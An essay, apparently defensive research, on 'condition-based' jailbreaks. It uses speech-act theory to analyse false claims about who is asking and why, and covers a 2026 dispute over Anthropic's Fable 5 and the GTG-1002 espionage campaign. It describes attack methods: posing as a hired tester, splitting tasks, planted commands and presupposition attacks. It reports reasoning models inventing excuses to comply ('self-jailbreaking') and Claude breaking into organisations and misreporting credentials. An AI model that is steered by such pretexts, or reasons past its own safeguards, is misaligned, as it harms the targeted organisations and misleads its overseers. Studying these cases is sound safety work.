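# Jailbreaks that exploit the conditions of a request rather than its content

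## What a request takes for granted, and how that can be attacked

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. The models discussed here are large language models, which generate the text replies in chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon. Many developers also run a safety classifier, a separate, smaller model that blocks requests or answers it classifies as harmful.

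Many jailbreaks are content-based, meaning they disguise the forbidden request, for example by putting it into a cipher or translating it into a language that the safety training barely covered. Others leave the request in ordinary words but falsify something it takes for granted: who is asking, why, with whose permission, what the model said earlier in the conversation, or whether the request is the whole task or only part of it. This second group includes tactics as different as falsely claiming to be a nurse and inventing an earlier conversation. It has no established name, so "condition-based jailbreak" serves here as a description.

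### How a good sentence can fail

Philosophers of language worked out in the middle of the twentieth century how a sentence with nothing wrong in it can fail because of its circumstances. Austin, in *How to do Things with Words*, looked at sentences that do something instead of reporting something, such as "I do" at a wedding or "I name this ship" at a launch. A sentence of this kind is neither true nor false, but it can be, in his word, unhappy. He gave six rules for its coming off, which later writers call felicity conditions:

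- A.1: There is an accepted procedure with a conventional effect, in which certain people say certain words in certain circumstances.
- A.2: The people and circumstances at hand are the right ones for that procedure.
- B.1: Everyone involved carries the procedure out correctly.
- B.2: They carry it out completely.
- Γ.1: Where the procedure is meant for people with certain thoughts or intentions, the participants have them.
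- Γ.2: The participants afterwards behave accordingly.

Breaking an A or B rule is a misfire, and the act is void. In Austin's example, a man nobody chose to name a ship smashes the bottle on it and announces a name, but the ship is not named. Breaking a Γ rule is an abuse, and the act still takes effect, so someone who promises without meaning to keep the promise has still promised.

A customer asks a pharmacist for a strong painkiller that the law allows only on prescription. The request takes for granted that a doctor wrote the prescription for this customer, that it is still valid, and that the customer intends to take the tablets for pain. If the customer forged the prescription, the exchange is a misfire in Austin's sense, because the procedure for dispensing never properly applied. If the prescription is genuine but the customer plans to sell the tablets, the exchange is closer to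 an abuse. The customer gets the tablets in both cases. Austin recognized that a void act still has consequences, as when a man who is already married goes through a second wedding and commits bigamy, even though the second marriage is void.

Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* builds on Austin and classifies speech acts partly by what they require of speaker and hearer. In Searle's theory, a request has preparatory conditions, which must hold beforehand, such as the hearer being able to do the thing. It also has a sincerity condition, the state of mind the speaker expresses, which for a request is wanting the hearer to do it. The speaker's standing relative to the hearer also matters. If a general asks a private to clean the room, that is probably an order, but the same words from a private to a general are at most a suggestion or a request.

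Searle's theory fits jailbreaks imperfectly. A man who pretends to be a nurse to get a dosage from a chat assistant meets Searle's sincerity condition, because he wants the answer. He has also made a real request, because anyone who speaks the language can make one. He is insincere when he says "I am a nurse", which he does not believe. So for jailbreaks, a "condition of a request" has to be defined more broadly than in Searle's list, as any fact about the asker, purpose, permission, history or setting that the request takes for granted and that the right answer depends on.

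A speaker can also make an unmet condition appear to be met without stating anything false. In an example from Searle's *What is a Speech Act?* (1965), Italian troops capture an American soldier, who wants them to believe he is a German officer. He recites the only line of German he knows, from a poem about the land where the lemon trees bloom, trusting that his captors know too little German to understand it. Searle argues that the line does not come to mean "I am a German officer" just because the soldier wants them to think so. The example also shows that a speaker can impersonate someone without saying anything false, as long as the audience cannot check.

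### What the model receives

The pharmacist can telephone the surgery, ask for identification or remember a face. A chat model has less to go on. Each time it produces a reply, the application around it assembles a single text out of several parts:

- the system prompt, in which the company that runs the application sets out what the model is for and what it should avoid;
- the message history, meaning the earlier turns of both the user and the model;
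- the user's new message;
- tool results, such as a web page that the model asked to read or the output of a program it ran.

Role tags tell the model whether each part of its input comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. In *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023) simplify this to an output *M*(*p.x*), where *M* is the model, *p* is the developer's prompt, *x* is whatever anyone else puts in, and the dot means that the two are joined end to end. In an ordinary chat set-up, the conversation history is also part of the input, and the model has no separate record to check it against.

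A role tag records where text came from, not whether it is true. If "I am a toxicologist at the city hospital" appears under the user's tag, the tag shows only that the user typed it. Tags are also less reliable as records of origin than they look. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces a whole family of attacks to the inability of language models to distinguish reliably between instructions from trusted parties and data from untrusted ones. Some attacks pass off an outsider's text as the model's own reasoning.

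Tools help only a little with checking a user's claims. A model with web search can confirm that the city hospital exists and employs toxicologists, but the results are more text and do not show that the user works there. The company that runs the application can do better by making users log in, checking a professional licence, and writing the outcome into the system prompt. The checking then happens outside the model, which still relies on the text it is given.

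A model can still weigh plausibility, for instance when a supposed toxicologist does not know the field's basic vocabulary. But if an honest user and a careful liar send the same words in the same setting, the model receives the same input and will treat them alike, apart from chance variation in the wording of its replies. The developer therefore has to choose between answering everyone who sends that text and refusing everyone.

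Suppose that a fraction *q* of the people who send a given text are honest, that answering an honest sender does *b* units of good, and that answering a dishonest one does *h* units of harm. Answering is better than refusing only when *qb* > (1 − *q*)*h*. If the harm is fifty times the benefit, *q* has to exceed 50/51, or about 98%. But refusing hurts the honest senders, and refusing a request that deserved an answer is usually called over-refusal. Verified information about the sender helps, as the pharmacist's telephone call does, because it splits the senders into groups with different values of *q*.

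### Telling the attacks apart

Prompt injection is a third kind of attack, besides the two sorts of jailbreak, in which a model follows instructions in text from someone with no right to instruct it. In a typical case, an attacker puts a sentence on a web page instructing any AI model that reads the page to forward the user's emails.

Two questions distinguish prompt injection, condition-based jailbreaks and content-based jailbreaks. The first is whether whoever wrote the instruction has standing to direct the model. If not, the attack is prompt injection, whatever the instruction asks for. If the instruction comes from the user, the second question is whether the model would be right to help if the request were stated in the plainest words and everything it takes for granted were true. If so, and the only problem is that something it takes for granted is false, the jailbreak is condition-based.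 If not, and the model helped because the wording kept it from recognising the request, the jailbreak is content-based.

The request "Find the security flaws in this program", sent to a chat model with the program's code, is dual-use, meaning that its answer can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The program's owner can use the list of flaws to repair the program, and an attacker can use the same list to break in.

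| Who sends it | What the sentence takes for granted | Does it hold? | Right answer | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program's owner | The program is the sender's to inspect | Yes | A full list, with repairs | Account or repository records |
| A tester the owner has hired | The owner agreed to the test, and this program is part of it | Yes, as far as the contract reaches | A full list, within the contract | The contract, or a call to the owner |
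| A student | The program is an exercise, or public code that anyone may study | Usually | A full explanation, with more care if the code runs a live service | The course page or the software licence |
| An intruder | The same as for the owner or the tester | No | No help with breaking in | Nothing; the owner would deny it |

The model receives the same words in all four cases, and it has the information in the last column only if someone supplies it. An intruder who expects a refusal can encode the request so that a filter misses it, which is a content-based attack. He can also claim to be the hired tester, which is a condition-based attack. Or he can hide an instruction to the model in one of the program's comments and wait for the real owner to submit the program for review. This is prompt injection, and its victim is the owner, whose own request was legitimate.

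### Authorisation as the underlying question

The table's lesson, that the words alone do not settle the answer, is also the thesis of Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the security of agents. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by deleting files or sending money. Siu and colleagues complain that the field judges attacks by their content (does this instruction look malicious, does this action sound harmful?) when it should judge them by authorisation, as older branches of computer security do. They want four properties to hold at every step an agent takes:

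- Source Authorization: whoever issued the command has the authority to issue it.
- Task Alignment: the agent's overall objective is a permitted one.
- Action Alignment: each single action serves that objective.
- Data Isolation: information stays within the users, sessions and privilege levels it belongs to.

As evidence, one of the authors went through all 45 attack tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two sets of tests where an attacker plants an instruction for an agent to find, and could construct a situation for every task in which a legitimate user would ask for the same action. Sending someone's passport and bank details to an outside address could be theft or part of a visa application through an agency. Adding an outsider to a software project as an owner could be sabotage or a way to bring in a new co-founder.

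This shows that each task has a legitimate reading, but not that the reading is likely, and some of the scenarios are strained. In one, a user forwards a Facebook security code to a "trusted partner", which is what fraudsters talk people into doing. Content still carries information about *q* in the inequality above, but it cannot push *q* to 0 or 1, and the 45 tasks are good evidence for that narrower point.

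The framework separates prompt injection from jailbreaks by which condition fails. Source Authorization fails in a prompt injection, such as when a web page instructs an agent. In a jailbreak, a logged-in user asks for something forbidden. The user is allowed to give instructions, so Source Authorization holds, but Task Alignment fails. Checking where a command came from therefore does not stop a jailbreak.

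Condition-based jailbreaks fit less well under the definition of jailbreaking that Siu and colleagues give, which is a request for an objective outside the permitted scope "under any context", such as weaponising a pathogen. Whether finding flaws in a program is permitted depends on the context. These jailbreaks fit better under a clause in the paper's definition of Task Alignment, which also counts as a violation any case where the person asking lacks the authority to authorise the objective. An intruder who poses as a tester fits that clause exactly. But the paper's examples mostly start from an authenticated user, and logging in proves only that someone holds an account, not that a third party hired them to attack its program.

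### Where the test gives no clear verdict

One of the paper's examples falls between two kinds of attack. A help-desk agent is looking into why a user named Bob cannot log in. In the support logs it finds a claim, sent from a spoofed address, that Bob is a verified administrator who should receive higher privileges for testing. The agent believes the claim, changes its plan, grants Bob administrator rights and stores the claim in its memory, so that it trusts Bob in a later session too. This is prompt injection, because the claim came from someone with no authority to instruct the agent. But the false statement about Bob did at least as much damage as any command, so it seems fairest to count the case as both kinds of attack.

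Users who tell a model to disregard its system prompt are also hard to classify under these definitions, because they are entitled to give instructions but not that one. Siu and colleagues call this direct prompt injection and group it with jailbreaks, under Task Alignment. Brodt and colleagues describe prompt injection and jailbreaking as steps of one attack, where injection gets the text in front of the model and jailbreaking gets past the model's refusal. They acknowledge that the boundary between the two is "often ill-defined". On their account, an injection may need no jailbreak if the planted text asks for something the model would do for anyone.

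A model should refuse some requests no matter who makes them. For example, a user might falsely claim to be a virologist and ask for help making a pathogen more dangerous. A public chat assistant should refuse even if the claim is true, so by the test this jailbreak is not condition-based. It is hardly content-based either, because nobody disguised the wording. If it succeeds, that is because the model treated the claim as relevant when it was not. Its mechanism puts it with the condition-based jailbreaks, but giving the model better ways to check the claim would not fix the problem.

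Role-play is harder to classify because neither label fits it well. Some well-known jailbreaks instruct the model to speak as a character without rules. This instruction doesn't misrepresent the asker or the purpose of the request, and a real recipe for explosives would be no safer to hand out if the fiction were true.

When a user splits a harmful job into small requests, the test also has to be applied to the whole series. Each request passes when taken alone, and the false assumption that each is the whole task shows only across the series. Sometimes the user claims nothing. He sends only the sentence about flaws in a program and lets the model assume a purpose, a situation at issue in the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Like Searle's soldier, he may have told no lie. Whether this counts as an attack then depends on his purpose, which only he knows.

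### The explanations of 2023

In 2023, Wei and colleagues gave the first influential account of why jailbreaks work, proposing two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions and continue text fluently, but they also train it to be safe. A prompt that sets these aims against each other, for instance by demanding that the reply begin with an enthusiastic yes, can lead the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from its general training to read many formats, including Base64-encoded text, but its safety training covers far fewer of them. It can therefore answer a request in an uncovered format that it would refuse in plain English.

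Mismatched generalisation explains many content-based jailbreaks well, but it and competing objectives explain less about condition-based ones. When a model helps a supposed tester find flaws in a program, it may be doing what both its helpfulness training and its safety training call for, given the false information it received. It need not have sacrificed safety to helpfulness or met an unfamiliar format. Competing objectives probably do play some part when the attacker forges earlier turns of the conversation, because the model's tendency to continue a text consistently then conflicts with its training to refuse.

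Also in 2023, Rao and colleagues sorted jailbreaks by the level of language on which they work, from spelling through vocabulary and syntax to meaning, with "pragmatic" jailbreaks at the top. Pragmatics, a field that Austin and Searle helped to found, is the study of what people convey beyond the literal sense of their words. Pragmatic jailbreaks exploit a model's ability to interpret such meaning. The paper's examples are pleading with the model, disguising a forbidden task as another kind of task, and inventing a situation in which the forbidden answer seems called for.

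The pragmatics category of Rao and colleagues comes closer to condition-based jailbreaks than anything in the two-cause account, but the two groups only overlap. The category includes pleading, which doesn't falsify any condition. It leaves out a technique that gives the model an unfinished sentence to complete, which Rao and colleagues classify as syntactic, even though their sample sentence misrepresents the conversation's history by implying that the model has just told the user something. When they re-sorted the techniques of Wei and colleagues, they put encodings under spelling, persona prompts under pragmatics, and poems and "style injection" under both. They note that one attack may combine several techniques.

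They also defined "jailbreak" very broadly. In their running example, a user jailbreaks a developer's English-to-Spanish translation tool by getting it to produce Hindi. The definition does not depend on harm, and it does not distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection. Siu's and Brodt's 2026 papers both separate the two, though in different ways.

Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, extends the linguistic approach and narrows it to the practical question of which text has the authority to direct which action. His benchmark consists of 18 short test items that draw on eight families of difficulty, including commands embedded in documents, quotation as opposed to use, authority, words such as "unless" that limit an instruction, and references such as "the previous instruction" that an attacker can redirect. Most items come in pairs built on nearly the same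 string. In one item, the model has to summarise a web page that contains the command to ignore the user and output the word BLUE. In its partner, the user gives much the same command directly. The model should describe the command in the first case and obey it in the second, because the user is entitled to instruct it and the web page is not.

In a pilot with three models, Reynolds counted 36 full successes among 54 answers. The models got both halves of a pair right in only 12 of 24 attempts. He does not present these counts as measurements of the models' safety, and they would be poor ones, because he labelled the answers himself and the forbidden content is only colour words and dummy secrets. Every pair also changes the kind of reply required along with the factor under test, so a failure cannot be attributed to that factor.

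The pilot's firmer result concerns the grading. Reynolds showed a language model the expected behaviour and had it grade all 54 answers. It agreed with his own labels in 66.7% to 98.1% of cases, depending on the type of label, but on none of the answers he had marked as carrying a safety risk. Published success rates for jailbreaks often depend on language-model judges like this one.

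## Unstated purpose: the 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which the company describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards. Three days later the US government restricted both over a reported jailbreak in which the user did not lie and, according to the fullest public account, asked Fable 5 to repair some code.

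### From release to suspension and back

The fullest account is *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post by Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security. Researchers at Amazon gave the model open-source programs with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic had shown Moussouris the Amazon paper privately, and she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

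Amazon is a cloud provider and a major investor in Anthropic. Unnamed sources told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June with a report showing how to reach parts of Mythos that threatened national security. At least five other companies also called. A source told Reuters (*Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says*, 2026) that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among those who raised concerns. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps such discussions private. The government attributed the finding to a "trusted partner", which *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identified as Amazon.

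Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, one of them told Axios. A source at Anthropic said a 1 p.m. call gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern, according to a company statement that Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced on his blog. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it suspended access for everyone. Willison's script, which sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute, stopped getting replies at 9:59 p.m.

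David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote the next day that officials had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been "overly confident" and had dismissed the finding as isolated. In a statement, Anthropic described the evidence it had heard as a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws.

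On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Gold reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to analyse and approve Fable 5. Public access returned on 1 July.

### Why the wording could not settle the matter

A programmer who wants to repair a security flaw has to find it first. *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) points out that an attacker could use the same process to learn where a program is weak. Anyone who compares the repaired version with the old one can see which lines changed, and so where the flaw was. A test of the repair can reveal more, because it often attempts the attack to check that it fails, and the attack may succeed if someone runs the test against an unrepaired copy. That may be why Moussouris refers to test scripts and Anthropic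 to a demonstrated exploit, though neither makes clear whether they mean the same output.

A defender needs all of this work too. Afterwards, the defender installs the fix, while the intruder looks for someone who hasn't installed it. A model can't tell from the request "Fix this code" which of them is asking, or whose code it is.

Proof of ownership would have revealed little about a sender's purpose, because much of the code was open source. Anyone may read and repair an open-source program, and strangers may be running it on their own machines. A sender can therefore be entitled to inspect the code while preparing to attack someone who uses it. In Austin's terms this is an abuse, because the sender has real permission but a wrong intention. The Amazon researchers did not commit this abuse, since they were testing public programs and flaws planted for the tests.

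By the test given earlier, the technique is a condition-based jailbreak, even though the second request called for much the same work as the first without mentioning security. A program's owner who explicitly asks for a security review should get one. Fable 5 refused the first request because of how Anthropic had set its classifiers.

### Anthropic's four categories and its safety margin

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should and should not block. It has four categories:

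| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malicious software, removal of stolen data, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
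| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow |

Anthropic writes that context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorisation, separates legitimate from harmful cases in the high-risk category. Its classifiers cannot reliably establish either, so a professional with a signed contract gets the same refusal as a criminal.

Anthropic calls the precaution in the third row the safety margin. A classifier makes mistakes near its boundary, so the company moves the boundary outwards to cover many requests that are probably harmless. Only requests that look very clearly safe then get through, and the classifier misses fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than at any earlier launch and expected the false alarms to frustrate users. In the inequality from the first section, a wider margin means requiring a higher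 share *q* of honest senders before the model answers.

Amazon's request fits two of these categories. Its wording fits the benign category, especially for flaws already in a public catalogue. But the repair required searching for flaws, which fits low-risk dual use because other models could find the same ones. That category overlaps heavily with the safety margin. Anthropic therefore calls the behaviour a borderline case that its safeguards blocked out of caution.

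The one demonstrated exploit is harder to classify as routine defensive work, which is how Anthropic describes everything the technique unlocked. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and writes that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. It supports its description by pointing out that weaker models could write the same demonstration. But its list considers whether a capability is available elsewhere only for finding flaws, not for exploiting them, so the exploit was high-risk on a strict reading of Anthropic's own categories.

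### How much the comparison with other models proves

Anthropic tested other models on the flaws from the Amazon report and states that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify them. It also tested eight models on the exploit, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the demonstration. These results come from Anthropic itself, which had a large stake in the dispute.

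About 100 outside security professionals made similar claims in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. They argued from their own experience that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and said they already used several other models for such work. Most of them, however, could not have read the Amazon paper.

The comparison affects the harm *h* in the inequality, because a refusal prevents very little if an intruder can get the same list of flaws from another model. If the additional harm from answering him is a tenth of the benefit from answering an honest user, the model should answer when more than 1 in 11 senders (about 9%) are honest, compared with about 98% in the first section's fifty-to-one case. This is also the reasoning behind treating flaws that only Fable 5 could find as a separate, high-risk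 matter.

The tests don't show how Fable 5 would have responded to the same request on harder material. Amazon's samples contained known flaws and planted ones, and eight models matched Fable 5 on this easy exercise, which is weak evidence about a difficult one. Kahn notes that the technique, as Moussouris described it, did not unlock the ability that made Mythos notable, finding several flaws and chaining them into an attack without human help. A test on code with subtler flaws would show whether the innocent wording could also unlock that ability.

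According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, administration officials looked beyond the particular flaws and reasoned that if researchers in the US could get around the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not raise the same concern because they fell below the bar set by Mythos. On this view, the finding mattered because it suggested that a very capable model's safeguards were inadequate. That concern is reasonable, but one narrow technique is weak evidence for it. Anthropic reported that 1,000 hours of testing by internal and external teams had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful requests.

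### Whether it was a jailbreak at all

Moussouris denies that it was a jailbreak. She argues that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that defenders go through the same loop of finding, fixing and testing every day. In her view, nobody can remove the behaviour without making the model worse at repairing code. Techzine rated the jailbreak "minor" at most, but conceded that outsiders knew little about the specifics. It also observed that Anthropic, which wants an industry standard for rating jailbreaks, has a stake in how the industry defines "jailbreak".

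Anthropic has used the word "jailbreak" in two ways. When an AI researcher separately claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, a spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities, such as developing bioweapons. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding, that technique would not meet the second condition. But in its post of 30 June, Anthropic defines jailbreaks simply as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and it describes those reported so far for Fable 5 as minor jailbreaks.

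Much of the dispute comes from the safety margin in Anthropic's classifiers, which were set to block some requests that Anthropic would have preferred to allow. When someone got one of these requests answered, the government could point out that they had bypassed the safeguard, and Moussouris could point out that they had obtained nothing it was meant to withhold. This report defines a jailbreak by what the safeguards are meant to withhold, so it is doubtful that the repairs qualify. The exploit demonstration more clearly qualifies, because Anthropic does intend to block exploits.

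Everyone in the argument had a stake in it. Moussouris reviewed the paper at Anthropic's request, and Kahn relays a report that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and resented Anthropic's choice of reviewer. Senator Mark Warner, who favours tighter rules on AI, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised doubts about whether security had driven the decision.

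### What the new classifier blocks

Anthropic trained a new classifier against the behaviour in the Amazon report and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company did not publish the number of trials behind this figure or a false-alarm rate, but it admits that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also says that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

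When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's own comparison, Opus 4.8 can find the flaws described in the Amazon report and write the same demonstration. The block may therefore do little to hinder an intruder who has those samples. It is useful because it keeps Fable 5 from answering similar requests about code where it might find more than other models would.

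Honest users bear a larger share of the burden. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had found the model too restrictive even at its first release. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that defenders do routine coding and debugging all day, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. She had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defence. A block rate above 99% doesn't refute her, since a filter can reach that rate by blocking honest users along with attackers.

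Anthropic has also begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A severity score can help a company decide how urgently to respond, but it cannot show who sent the code.

### Context that a model could infer

Fable 5 could not have worked out from "fix this code" what the sender would do with the repairs, however well it reasoned. Other messages omit information that an attentive reader can infer. The question "Has Anna stopped smoking?" takes for granted that she used to smoke, which linguists call a presupposition. A job reference that praises only the candidate's handwriting suggests that the rest is poor, which is an implicature. Chen, Zi and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* that safety training neglects such meanings because it mostly teaches models to refuse prompts with openly harmful wording.

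They tested the idea on social prejudice. Their attack adds a remark to an innocuous scene, and the remark implies a stereotype about a group without using a hostile word. In one version, the model has to work from what the remark presupposes, and in the other, from what it implies. The aim is to draw out prejudiced content that the remark did not contain.

The targets were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B. Chen and colleagues ran each on material from three test sets, covering social stereotypes, indirectly hateful posts and requests for program code that discriminates against a group. They compared their two versions with a direct request for the prejudiced output, based on the same altered scene, and with two earlier attacks that build up to a harmful request over several turns. A language model from DeepSeek judged whether each answer contained stereotypical,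 hateful or discriminatory content. Averaged over the twelve combinations of model and test set, the attack success rates were:

| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Presupposition version | 77.7% |
| Implicature version | 66.8% |
| Direct request | 23.3% |
| ActorAttack (multi-turn) | 23.3% |
| Crescendo (multi-turn) | 17.6% |

The widest gap was for Claude Opus 5.5 on indirectly hateful posts, where the direct request succeeded 4.3% of the time and the presupposition version succeeded 88.0% of the time. Discriminatory code was harder to obtain, and the implicature version got it in only 19% to 34% of attempts, depending on the model. Raising Claude's reasoning from off to its highest setting somewhat lowered the presupposition version's success rate, from 95.1% to 80.0% on stereotypes, from 88.0% to 82.2% on hateful posts and from 70.4% to 65.0% on code.

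These rates probably overstate the harm, because a judge that looks only for stereotypical content may count responses that spell out what a prejudiced character must believe without endorsing it. Three human annotators checked 100 cases, but they assessed whether the inferences were relevant, whether they concerned the right group and whether the resulting stereotypes were distinct, not whether the responses were harmful.

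The study also covers only social harms, so its percentages can't be applied to requests about software. But it shows that models can miss a harmful assumption that can be inferred from the text they are given. Better training could in principle correct this.

### Purposes that the model supplies itself

When a request doesn't state its purpose, some models assume a harmless one. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. When asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model noted the problem but went on to help, supposing that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. The user had not said this. Others supposed that the question was hypothetical or for a story. Yong and Bach call it self-jailbreaking when a model reasons its way past its own safeguards without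 the user trying to deceive it.

They compared openly available reasoning models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters with the original models, which developers had trained further on mathematics, science or programming. The extra training was not intended to weaken safety. On StrongReject, a set of 313 plainly harmful requests, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and the reasoning versions did so 60% to 95% of the time. A language model scored the answers from 1 (completely safe) to 5, with the threshold for harm set at 2.

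Self-jailbreaking accounted for 20% to 60% of those harmful answers, so much of the decline has some other cause. GPT-5 identified the cases, and Yong and Bach checked its accuracy against 250 chains of reasoning that they had labelled by hand. Of the cases GPT-5 flagged, 93.9% were correct, and it caught 93.0% of the real instances.

The models could recognise harmful requests, so ignorance does not explain the behaviour. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal in its written reasoning. When asked only to classify the same 313 prompts, the reasoning models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe.

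To test whether the invented excuses had any effect, Yong and Bach identified two patterns in the internal activity of one model, s1.1-7B, and measured how each shifted from sentence to sentence. One pattern was associated with complying and the other with treating a request as harmful. In 102 examples, they regenerated the sentence containing the excuse until it no longer made one, keeping the earlier reasoning the same. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9, while the replacements changed them by −0.2 and 0.1 respectively. When the researchers strengthened the harmfulness pattern just after an excuse, the model refused more often, which is further evidence that the excuse had helped lead it to comply.

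A charitable guess about the asker's purpose is sometimes reasonable. Most people who ask a model to fix their code presumably want it fixed, and a model that treated every such request as suspicious would be useless. Yong and Bach's results concern requests they chose because a model should refuse them, whatever it guesses about the asker's purpose.

As a remedy, the researchers retrained s1.1-7B from its original model with as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety mixed into the 1,000 science and mathematics problems. The retrained model refused more than 95% of requests on the safety tests and kept its reasoning ability. Invented excuses still appeared in about 37% of the cases where it gave a safe answer.

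## False claims of identity and authorisation

In 2025 a group of hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it for defensive testing. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), they were a Chinese state-sponsored group, and they used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack roughly 30 organisations. Unlike the researchers who got Fable 5 to fix code without stating their purpose, the hackers gave a false one.

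### The cover story and the campaign

Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025 and calls the group GTG-1002. Its targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, but the CyberScoop article *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported at least 30 breaches.

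Anthropic published two differing accounts of the lie. In the full report, the operators lied about themselves, claiming to be employees of security firms. In the shorter summary, they told Claude that it was the employee, which gave the model a part to play and so fits better with "role-play", the full report's word for the trick. In both accounts, the operators also claimed that the work was defensive testing. That claim mattered most because it implied that the targets' owners had agreed, as with the intruder in the first section who poses as a hired tester. Besides lying, the operators divided the work into small tasks that each looked harmless.

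A human operator entered a target, and software the group had built passed tasks to Claude. Claude mapped the target's systems, searched them for flaws, wrote code to exploit the flaws, collected passwords and keys, and used these to reach further systems. It also sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. In one example, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting account details from a database and creating a hidden user account for later access. The operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and choosing what to take.

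Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign, for instance to approve the move from scouting to breaking in. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first gave the rate as thousands per second in its summary, then corrected it the next day. Claude also reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

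Anthropic writes that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection in mid-September 2025, and does not describe Claude coming to doubt the story. It then spent ten days banning accounts and notifying the affected organisations. Few real testers work on so many unrelated organisations at that speed, and a provider that watches accounts over time can notice this when a model handling one task cannot. Anthropic noticed only after some of the intrusions had succeeded.

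A list of GTG-1002's hacking techniques would not have exposed the group either. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, using ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. GTG-1002 got the highest possible risk score, 100, but its 30 techniques were comparable to those of dozens of medium-risk accounts. The paper attributes the difference to the surrounding software, which let Claude chain one stage of an attack to the next. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, including lone individuals, had since adopted this way of working.

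### What outside experts disputed

Much of the criticism was about missing evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let others recognise the same intruder. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that defenders cannot tell without them whether they were victims too. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared the indicators privately with firms and research labs.

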